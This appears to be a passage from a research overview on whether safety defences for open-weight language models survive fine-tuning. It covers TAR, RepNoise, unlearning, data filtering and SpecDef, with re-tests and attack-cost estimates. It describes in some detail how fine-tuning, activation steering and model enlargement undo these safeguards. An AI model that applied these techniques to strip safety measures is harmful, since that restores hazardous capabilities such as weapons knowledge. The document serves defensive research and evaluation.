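Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. Zhao told the University of Chicago Magazine that Glaze reached five million in 21 months, and it later approached seven million. Nightshade passed 250,000 in its first five days, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. By mid-2025 Glaze and Nightshade together had about 8.8 million downloads.

The number of regular users is probably much smaller than the number of downloads, since some people try a program once and others download every update. When Glaze had 1.3 million downloads, Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab* put the number of artists using Glaze's free web version in the thousands. These figures also don't show what share of online pictures are cloaked.

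Evidence about imitators is even scarcer. The Glaze team reported that several groups tried to get past the tool in its first three months, and that the two most serious attempts failed. These groups wanted to test Glaze or announce that they had beaten it, and may differ from people who just want pictures in a particular artist's style. Nobody appears to have measured how often ordinary imitators encounter cloaked pictures, or whether they then remove the cloak, choose another artist or train on the pictures without noticing.

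## Do tamper-resistant models stay resistant when training continues?

Most tamper-resistant models lose their resistance when training continues. In the broadest tests published so far, nearly every defended model became more harmful, usually much more, once researchers trained it for longer or tried enough variations of the training. Some defences slowed the increase in harm, and others left the attacker with a less capable model. A developer who publishes a model's weights has to choose a defence before knowing which attacks it will face, as does an artist who posts a cloaked picture.

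*A Few Steps Further*, by researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham in India, examines how fifteen of these defences work, twelve of them from 2025 or later. It sorts them by their intended effect on an attacker and by the formula the developer minimises when building the defence.

### Two strategies and four formulas

An attacker who fine-tunes a model for harm wants it to answer harmful requests and stay capable enough for the answers to be useful. Twelve of the fifteen methods try to block the harmful learning, so that the model keeps refusing, or fails to learn, while the attacker trains it. The paper calls this anchoring. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the harmful training work but makes it ruin the model's other abilities.

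The formulas combine several losses. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from the desired text, and training changes the model's weights, written *θ*, to reduce the loss. HarmLoss(*θ*) is low when the model readily produces harmful answers, SafeLoss(*θ*) is low when it refuses harmful requests, and CapLoss(*θ*) is low when it does well on ordinary tasks. Every formula includes AlignLoss(*θ*) = SafeLoss(*θ*) + CapLoss(*θ*), because the developer wants to publish a model that is safe and useful.

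Six of the methods, including two called Vaccine and VAA, try to keep the model's good behaviour stable under small changes. Their general formula is:

minimise over *θ*: [max over *δ* in Δ of AlignLoss(*θ* + *δ*)] + *λ* × CapLoss(*θ*)

Here *δ* is a change to the weights or to the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Δ is the set of changes the developer considers, and *λ* sets how heavily capability counts. Training searches for the change in Δ that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights until even that change does little damage. The formula offers no protection against changes outside Δ, and an attacker who keeps training can make larger changes than Δ includes.

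RepNoise, short for representation noising, instead tries to remove the information that harmful training would build on:

minimise over *θ*: AlignLoss(*θ*) − *β* × HarmLoss(*θ*) + *α* × Purge(*θ*; *D*)

*D* is a set of harmful examples, and *α* and *β* set the strength of the two added terms. Because of the minus sign, training increases HarmLoss. Purge is large when the activations for harmful text still have a usable structure, which RepNoise measures by how much they differ from random noise. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three parts of the training: weakening the model's ability to predict harmful answers, preserving its performance on harmless tasks, and pushing the activations for harmful text towards noise.

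*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise, a defence that makes a model's activations on harmful requests random at every layer. Suppose, for simplicity, that a layer has only two activations. Before the defence, one kind of harmful request produces values near (8, 1) and another produces values near (1, 8), so later layers can respond differently to each. Afterwards, both kinds produce values scattered at random around (0, 0), which give later layers no information about the request. The paper also found that the number of examples used to build the defence had a major effect on its quality.

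The most flexible formula has the developer simulate an attack during training:

minimise over *θ*: AlignLoss(*θ*) + *λ* × *R*(*θ*′), where *θ*′ = SimAttack(*θ*; *D*)

The weights after the simulated attack are *θ*′, and *R* is a penalty for whatever the developer doesn't want to find in them. Booster uses the formula for blocking, by penalising any fall in HarmLoss after one harmful training step. CTRAP uses it for self-destruction, by training the attacked model to respond to ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. KT-IPA combines simulated attacks with the removal of harmful information.

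SEAM and SDD tie harmful learning to a loss of ability without simulating an attack:

minimise over *θ*: AlignLoss(*θ*) + Couple(*θ*; *D*, *C*)

*C* is a set of ordinary tasks. The gradient of a loss determines which way training moves the weights to reduce that loss. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful text and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions, so a step that lowers HarmLoss should raise CapLoss. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. An attacker has to undo this training, and the developers hope that doing so will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

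### How TAR simulates its attackers

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is the best-known defence that trains against simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give its objective, which in simplified notation is:

minimise over *θ*: *λ*₁ × (average over simulated attacks of Resist(attack(*θ*))) + *λ*₂ × Retain(*θ*)

In the version of TAR that restricts knowledge about weapons, the developer first applies an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the activations for hazardous text, much as RepNoise does, and then trains the model for a further 750 rounds. In each round, the program runs simulated attacks of 64 steps on the current model and measures how well the attacked versions handle hazardous text. It then changes the pre-attack weights so that attacked versions should do worse next time. Calculating exactly how a change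 to those weights would affect the attacked model isn't always feasible, so TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift added to them.

The Retain term protects the model's ordinary abilities. For harmless text, it adds the model's usual prediction loss to the squared distance between the model's current activations and its activations before the 750 rounds.

The choice of Resist mattered a great deal. When the team tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Training for high entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words, worked better and eventually held back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

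Tamirisa and colleagues tested a tamper-resistant version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps. They measured hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
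| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

These results were much better than those of earlier methods. A model treated with an unlearning method called RMU, for example, scored 31.2% in biosecurity before the attacks and 64.9% after them. TAR also withstood attacks several times longer than those used in its training. But it lowered the model's score on general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average, and the paper acknowledges that some kinds of fine-tuning overcame the defence. A second version, which protects refusals, did less well. After tampering, prompts designed to bypass refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

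### The first re-test of TAR and RepNoise

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the first major re-test of TAR and RepNoise. The team, from Princeton and Google, tested the models that the defences' developers had released, using only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed each defence could withstand.

Researchers first repeated some of the original tests with the developers' own code, running each test five times and changing only the random seed used in training. TAR's developers had reported that two of three particular attacks failed completely and that the third restored the biosecurity score to only about 45%. In the repeats, the most successful run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions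 after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 examples. In several of the repeated tests, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

The original numbers all fell within the range of the repeats, so there is no sign that either team misreported its results. A single run is unreliable when the outcome depends partly on chance. If an attack works one time in three, a researcher who runs it once will probably conclude that the defence held, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

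Other small changes, such as using different but standard training software, also overturned the original conclusions. Even without tampering, the first version of TAR did better on the knowledge test than it should have. It scored about 25% in the original format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues presented the questions differently and read the full answers. The project's code page, *tamper-resistance* (2024), records that the developers replaced this model on 14 October 2024 because its training data was contaminated. The replacement no longer had the question-format problem, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

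Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results over many attacks, because an attacker needs only one that works. TAR's developers claimed resistance to 28 attacks, but in the biosecurity test 20 of those were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same data. In the re-test, training on unrelated material brought back much of the harmful information, which suggests that neither defence had removed it.

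The team points to the ratings of home safes as a model for more careful claims. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 training steps, but the February 2025 version of the TAR paper, two months after the re-test, claims only "hundreds of steps".

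### What happens over three passes through the data

Qi and colleagues varied how attackers trained, while *A Few Steps Further* tested what happens when they train in the same way for longer. It applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) separately to each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the set three times in 3,375 steps. Repeating this at three training intensities gave 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 runs. Another 12 runs attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison.

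The team measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run and plotted them as "cost curves". For harmfulness, a separate model scored the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from 0 to 1 for how useful each answer was for the harmful purpose. Capability was the average score on four sets of multiple-choice questions, 600 questions in all.

In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. A rise of 0.022 hardly matters in practice, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest intensity, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one finished at 0.528.

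The paper concludes that current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. The delay often seems to have been short, because harmfulness usually rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended models. The attacker also didn't always have to sacrifice capability. On Llama-2 at the highest intensity, the harmfulness of the model with the Vaccine defence rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its capability increased from 0.451 to 0.537.

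The Zephyr model protected with VAA was the exception, as its harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any attack intensity. But its capability before the attack was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so the developer would have had to give up more than a third of the capability score for this protection. VAA did much worse on the other models, and the experiment doesn't show why Zephyr was different.

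In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful model but damaged it. VAA on Qwen3 reached a harmfulness of 0.363 at the highest intensity and then fell back to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, close to the score from guessing on four-option questions. An attacker would have little use for that model. CTRAP is supposed to make harmful training ruin the model, but the damage was much milder on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

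The experiment has several limits, most of which the paper acknowledges:

- Each run happened only once, which is a weakness given how much luck affected the results for TAR and RepNoise.
- All the attacks used the same data and the same training goal.
- The team tested neither RepNoise nor TAR, and no other method based on removing harmful information.
- The capability questions had also helped the team choose the settings for four of the defences, so they were not an independent check.
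- SAM-unlearning's developers had designed it to remove knowledge about biology, and the team adapted it to make models refuse harmful requests.
- Three passes is still a finite budget, so VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack.

The paper doesn't report total computing hours, so it is hard to convert the attack budget into dollars. If Casper and colleagues are right that thousands of steps can cost only tens of dollars, nearly any attacker could afford the attacks that broke most of these defences.

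### Searching for the worst case

An attacker can also try many approaches and keep the best result. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test for this and applied it to 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences such as TAR.

TamperBench covers nine kinds of tampering. Two are ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Six use harmful data, and the ninth alters the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. For each model and attack, a program made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most harmful result that met a rule about capability.

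Under that rule, the tampered model must keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that scored 45% before tampering must score at least 40.5% afterwards. Without the rule, a search for the most harmful model can produce one that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. In one such search, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues used a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions and found that when a model's score dropped by a tenth or more, its scores on four other tests of ability usually did too.

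Even with this restriction, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Some models started closer to that score than others, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64 before tampering.

TAR did better than the other defences, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But before any tampering, the model with TAR scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored 0.45. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of the difference, and wrong answers for the rest. Part of TAR's advantage may reflect this loss of ability, since the harmfulness score depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is.

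The team also built seven defences from scratch into three models and attacked all 21 resulting models. Four of the defences made almost no difference to average harmfulness under malicious attacks on the two chat models. Two others cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score to below 0.1 and still left it harmful after tampering. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

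Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and very little harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster for this attack, and it then reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Such a defence could still protect against accidents and half-hearted attempts, even though the same models scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness under a full-strength attack.

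Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. Under one type of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3 scored 0.93 with 70 billion parameters and 0.83 with 8 billion. TamperBench did not test any defended models of that size. Its results also cover only refusals, so they don't show how well a model resists if it never learned the dangerous material.

### Can a defence make training too slow to be worthwhile?

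The results so far concern particular defences, and someone might still invent a better one. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility with a proof. It treats a defence as a way to increase the number of training steps an attacker needs, and examines how far that number can be raised.

For an idealised, bowl-shaped loss and the fastest method that uses gradients alone, the number of steps that guarantees success is about:

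√(2*L* × *d*² / *ε*) − 1

Here *d* is the distance from the current weights to the ones the attacker wants, *ε* is how close to the lowest possible loss the attacker needs to get, and *L* describes how sharply the loss can curve. Sharp curvature forces the attacker to take small steps, because large ones overshoot. If *L* is 100 times larger, the attacker needs about 10 times as many steps.

A defender can do little about *d*, the distance between a pretrained model's weights and those for a new task, because it is usually already small. Trapping the attacker at a bad solution is also impractical, because such traps are rare and hard to find. The remaining option is to increase the curvature. Rosati and colleagues did this with SpecDef, a method that barely changes a model's answers until someone trains it. At high enough strength, it made models with 8 and 20 billion parameters break down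 under ordinary fine-tuning. It would also stop harmless fine-tuning, such as adapting a model to a minority language.

The paper then proves that an informed attacker can undo this kind of protection. A model's weights form large tables of numbers called matrices, and each matrix can stretch its input by up to a certain factor. A defender raises the curvature by raising the largest of these factors, *M*. Under the theorem, an attacker willing to train a model about *k* times as large can reduce *M* to its *k*th root, *M*^(1/*k*).

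Suppose the defender sets *M* to 1,000,000. An attacker can reduce it to 1,000 by making the model twice as large, to 100 by making it three times as large, and to 10 by making it six times as large. The attacker's work grows in proportion to the size of the model, while the defence weakens much faster. To make the attacker quadruple the model instead of doubling it, the defender would have to square *M*.

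Experiments on a small chat model fit the general pattern. As the strength of SpecDef rose from 100,000 to 10 million, the model needed to undo it grew from about 4 to 10 times the size of the defended model. At the highest strength, the attack needed 9.3 GB of memory, up from 1.63 GB, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Many consumer graphics cards have that much memory. If fine-tuning costs tens of dollars, even a tenfold increase would raise the bill only to hundreds.

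A second theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about the data and the model's design, a defender can increase the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. Any defence that works by raising curvature in this way is therefore open to the same attack.

The proof is less informative about defences that do something other than slow training, such as SEAM and SDD, which are meant to make successful training useless to the attacker. Rosati and colleagues argue that earlier methods fit within their framework, but *A Few Steps Further* points out that blocking methods need not all shape the loss in the same way. The evidence against self-destruction methods like SEAM and SDD is therefore mainly experimental, and nobody has shown that every such method must fail. Rosati and colleagues also suggest looking into special hardware and encryption, but they have not shown that either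 would work for open weights.

The theorem also allows for defences that stop only some people. An attacker has to know about the method and have the skill to use it, and many would-be misusers may not. Such a defence could also prevent accidental damage, since someone who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose has no reason to undo it. The analysis doesn't cover attackers rich enough to train their own model from scratch, whom no defence in the weights would stop.

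Alongside the proof, the team re-tested ten earlier defences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by counting the training steps needed to raise its biosecurity score above 60%. At four of the five training settings, TAR took between 66 and 126 steps on average, RepNoise took 30 to 40, and a model with no defence took 10 to 30. At the remaining setting, neither defended model passed 60% within 510 steps, but an attacker could choose a different setting. TAR multiplied the number of steps an attacker needed several times, but the undefended model needed very few. The comparison also slightly overstates TAR's benefit, because the undefended model started at 48% and had less to learn.

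### Release and defeat dates

Rosati and colleagues first posted the RepNoise paper on 23 May 2024, and Tamirisa and colleagues posted the TAR paper on 1 August. Qi and colleagues published their re-test of both defences on 10 December. The dates for other defences are less exact, and the years below may be when a paper appeared at a conference, not when it first circulated.

| Defence | First published | First public defeat | Time between |
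|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 23 May 2024 | 10 December 2024 | 201 days |
| TAR | 1 August 2024 | 10 December 2024 | 131 days |
| Vaccine, Booster | 2024 | 2026 at the latest | Under 3 years |
| SDD, SAM-unlearning | 2025 | 2026 at the latest | Under 2 years |
| VAA | 2025 | 2026 at the latest, but not on Zephyr | Under 2 years |
| CTRAP | 2026 at the latest | 2026 | Unclear |
| SpecDef | 2025 | 24 February 2026 | Under 14 months |

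Even the exact intervals could be shorter under a stricter count. The TAR paper reports that RepNoise failed its tests. If the paper's first version included those tests, RepNoise lasted only 70 days. RepNoise's developers had warned that more forceful training could defeat it. The TAR paper also reports that a common type of fine-tuning largely removed TAR's own protection. Qi and colleagues consider this a security failure in its own right, and by that standard TAR had a known defeat from the time its developers reported the result.

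The longer intervals in the table probably reflect a lack of testing more than greater strength. *A Few Steps Further* defeated most of the six defences it tested with ordinary fine-tuning that anyone could have tried when those defences were released. SpecDef is unusual because its developers also published the way to undo it.

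## Does removing knowledge last longer than blocking it?

Most of the defences in the last section leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop an attacker from getting at it. A developer can instead try to remove the knowledge after pretraining (unlearning) or keep the model from ever learning it by filtering the training data. Unlearning has proved about as easy to undo as ordinary refusal training. Filtering has withstood far more fine-tuning in some tests, but even that much fine-tuning costs an attacker only tens of dollars for models of the sizes tested so far.

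### How unlearning works

Ideally, an unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data. A developer could guarantee this by pretraining again without that data, but that costs as much as the first pretraining. Unlearning methods are meant to approximate the same result with a little extra training. They use two collections of text, a forget set covering the knowledge to remove and a retain set covering the knowledge to keep.

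The most-tested method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* in March 2024. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. In simplified notation, RMU solves this problem:

minimise over *θ*: average over forget text of ‖*h*(*x*; *θ*) − *u*‖² + *α* × average over retain text of ‖*h*(*x*; *θ*) − *h*(*x*; *θ*₀)‖²

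Here *h*(*x*; *θ*) is the list of activations at one layer when a model with weights *θ* processes the text *x*, and *θ*₀ is the original set of weights. The first term pulls the activations for forget text towards *u*, a fixed list of random numbers. The second term keeps the activations for retain text close to their original values, and *α* sets how strongly it does so.

Suppose the layer has only two activations. Before unlearning, one virology question produces (6, 2), another produces (1, 7), and a recipe produces (3, 3). If *u* is (−5, 4), unlearning moves the activations for both virology questions close to *u* and leaves those for the recipe near (3, 3). Later layers receive the same meaningless signal for both questions, so the model has to guess.

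But a model can only send virology questions to *u* if it can still detect that they are about virology. Its weights may also still contain the facts, along with a mechanism that scrambles the signal before the model can use them.

### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

A model that has lost a fact and a model that can't access it get the same score on a quiz. Researchers have therefore often measured relearning time, the amount of further training needed to bring the score back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain why this measure is ambiguous. If the score returns after 200 steps, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught the material again, and there is no reliable baseline for how long each should take. A defence that slows all training would also appear to have removed knowledge.

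Their own test uses facts that don't help in guessing one another. For example, knowing the dates of a hundred other events doesn't help someone work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The tester has a model unlearn all the facts, retrains it on four-fifths of them, and asks about the remaining fifth. The retraining can't have taught the model those answers, so if it gets them right, they must still have been in the weights after the unlearning.

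Deeb and Roger also define complete removal mathematically:

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

*Y* is the correct answer to a question, *U*(*θ*) is the model's weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If the mutual information between *Y* and *U*(*θ*) is zero, the weights contain no trace of the answer. For example, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights would not have been predictably different.

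They tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and considered only unlearned models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other material. To measure how much knowledge returned, they retrained both the unlearned and original models, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by the original's. For facts learned in pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% for every method.

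Lucky guesses inflate this ratio somewhat. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, for a ratio of 36%. But 88% is much too high to come from guessing alone.

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned models on made-up birthdays and then applied unlearning to those facts. Unlearning looked more effective on the birthdays than on facts from pretraining. Other researchers have often tested unlearning on facts taught this way, so they may have overestimated how well it works on what a model learned in pretraining.

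### How quickly unlearned knowledge comes back

A month earlier, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had compared unlearning with refusal training on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters that scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. RMU cut this score to 29.9%, and refusal training on the same topics cut it to 27.9%. After a very small amount of further training on unrelated material, the RMU model scored 61.6% and the refusal-trained model 57.0%. RMU was therefore slightly easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on.

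Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's score to 64.7% without changing its weights, by altering its activations as it ran. No training took place, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning rather than been relearned.

RMU's developers had designed it for models that outsiders can reach only through prompts, and they had reported that fine-tuning could undo it. Che, Casper and colleagues, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), tested eight ways of removing abilities from a model and found all of them vulnerable to some extent. *Deep Ignorance* reports that circuit breaking did best in that comparison. Circuit breaking resembles RMU, but trains the model so that its activations for harmful text have nothing in common with the original ones.

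The re-test by Rosati and colleagues that found small delays for TAR and RepNoise also covered seven unlearning methods. At four of the five training settings, models treated with six of the methods took 20 to 73 steps on average to pass 60% on the biology questions, and models treated with the seventh took 50 to 223. In most cases that is only a few dozen steps more than the undefended model needed.

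### Leaving the knowledge out

The main reason to expect more from filtering, given by Casper and colleagues, is that models get most of their core knowledge from pretraining, and later training does less to change it. A model that never sees the dangerous material should have no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to uncover.

*Deep Ignorance* tested this in August 2025 on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter version of its filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords related to biological threats, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the milder version, for part of the data, a small classifier checked the suspect documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the team saw no loss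 of ability in unrelated subjects.

The team also had to fix the test, because someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with defences added after pretraining. But the longest test ended at 10,000 steps, so the results don't show how much training would break the defence.

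Training on unrelated text also didn't raise the filtered models' scores, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is better evidence that the knowledge was absent than the 10,000-step result, because unrelated text can revive hidden knowledge, as it did for RMU, but can't teach a model biology.

Later results don't support the strong claim by Casper, one of the study's lead researchers, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training (University of Oxford, 2025). In the re-test by Rosati and colleagues, the strictly filtered model started at 41%, partly because some questions are easy to guess. It passed 60% after about 126 steps at one training setting, but had reached only 48% after 510 steps at another. The two studies used different tests and training arrangements, so 126 steps in one can't be compared directly with 10,000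 in the other, and step counts mean little without the details of the attack.

An attacker can also get around filtering without fine-tuning, by putting the missing information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included that abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use such information, so combining it with filtering helped. None of the defences, alone or combined, held up when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

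How much this weakness matters depends on the task. As the paper points out, a person who already has the right document can read it without a model, but a model could still help someone who has hundreds of documents and doesn't understand them.

Filters also miss things. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by 33%. A score of 40% on four-option questions, for example, where guessing gets 25%, would have fallen to 35%. Much of the ability remained, perhaps because the filter missed documents or because the model worked things out from permitted ones.

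A model can contain no information about a task and still learn it almost at once, as *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves. The paper also disputes that filtering the training data explains the resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Its experiments on those models used three runs and a much shorter attack than the original study's, so they cast doubt on that explanation but do not settle the question.

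### Filtering single words

A document filter must keep or discard each document whole. If a news report about a civil war contains two sentences about a disease, the filter must either leave them in or discard the entire report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trying to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology.

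The researchers first used a tool for interpreting a model's activations to mark the medical tokens in a sample of documents, then trained a small classifier to mark them in the rest. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. The other version, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the original token.

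In the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token removal slowed the learning of medical text during pretraining by a factor of over 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. If pretraining took 7,000 hours, a model trained with token removal would end up about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model is after one hour. A model trained with document filtering would match an ordinary model after about 233 hours.

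Slowdown measures how little the model knows at release, not how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to teach it. To measure the latter, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered one. For the largest model, this took 13 times as many tokens with token removal as with RMU, 3 times as many with loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many with document filtering. Token removal therefore beat document filtering by a factor of about 230 in slowdown, but by a factor of about 9 in fine-tuning tokens needed.

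Token filtering also worked well alongside refusal training. Models with token removal could still learn to recognise medical questions despite their lack of medical knowledge. After refusal training, they refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and still answered other questions normally. Models with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

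### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Some researchers let the model learn the dangerous material but train it so that the knowledge collects in a small group of parameters, which they delete before release. Cloud and colleagues proposed a version called gradient routing in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues developed the idea further in 2025. When the model reads a document labelled as dangerous, training mainly changes the chosen parameters.

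Such methods could cope with labelling mistakes better than a filter does. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model can learn from it. With gradient routing, the chosen parameters already deal with that subject, so in principle they may absorb much of what the missed document teaches. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the developer also gets two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. It is still unclear how long the reduced model would withstand fine-tuning compared with the best filtered models.

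### Training against the knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data, then went beyond filtering by using some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting those documents. Glarou and Jaggi compared this method with other defences by counting how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one.

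| Defence | Tokens to undo it, 113 million parameters | Tokens to undo it, about 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression was about 20 times as durable as document filtering alone in the larger model, and its advantage grew with model size. However, every defence failed during the test, and 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The advantage over token filtering may also be temporary, because the two kinds of model ended up equally good at answering medical questions when the attack continued.

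Document filtering held up worse here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. This is probably because an unfiltered model with a billion parameters and a short pretraining doesn't know much medicine, so a filtered one has little to catch up on. The studies also measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the models predicted medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* used questions. Medicine is also a large subject that overlaps with many others, which makes it harder to keep out of the training data than a narrow topic.

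### From steps to dollars

Filtering training data is already a common safeguard for open-weight models in biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants. In October 2025, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* tested how well such filtering works. According to Scale, an AI company that took part, the tests showed that harmful knowledge may persist inside a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. A month later, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found that further training could improve some of the abilities that Evo 2's developers had tried to restrict.

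Neither group could compare Evo 2 with a version trained on unfiltered data, so it was hard to tell how much ability the filter had removed or how much of it came back. To make that comparison possible, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance.

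They measured the computation needed in exaFLOPs, which are a billion billion calculations each. For the largest model, full recovery on the task that needed the most computation took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. The range is wide because the team checked this model at only four points during fine-tuning. An H100, a leading AI chip of recent years, can do about a thousand trillion calculations a second at best, and the team assumed that an attacker would achieve 34% of that. The attack would then take 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour.

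Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of the fine-tuning behind the record set by *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Assuming this covers all four runs, they estimate that one full run needed close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. A separate calculation gives a similar answer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million is about 13 exaFLOPs, slightly less than the low end for the protein model.

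The forum essay on tamper resistance put the cost of the same record at about $200. The estimates may differ because the 17 hours can be read as describing one run or four. If they describe one run, two chips at $5 an hour each would cost $170. Almost anyone who wants to fine-tune a model could afford either amount.

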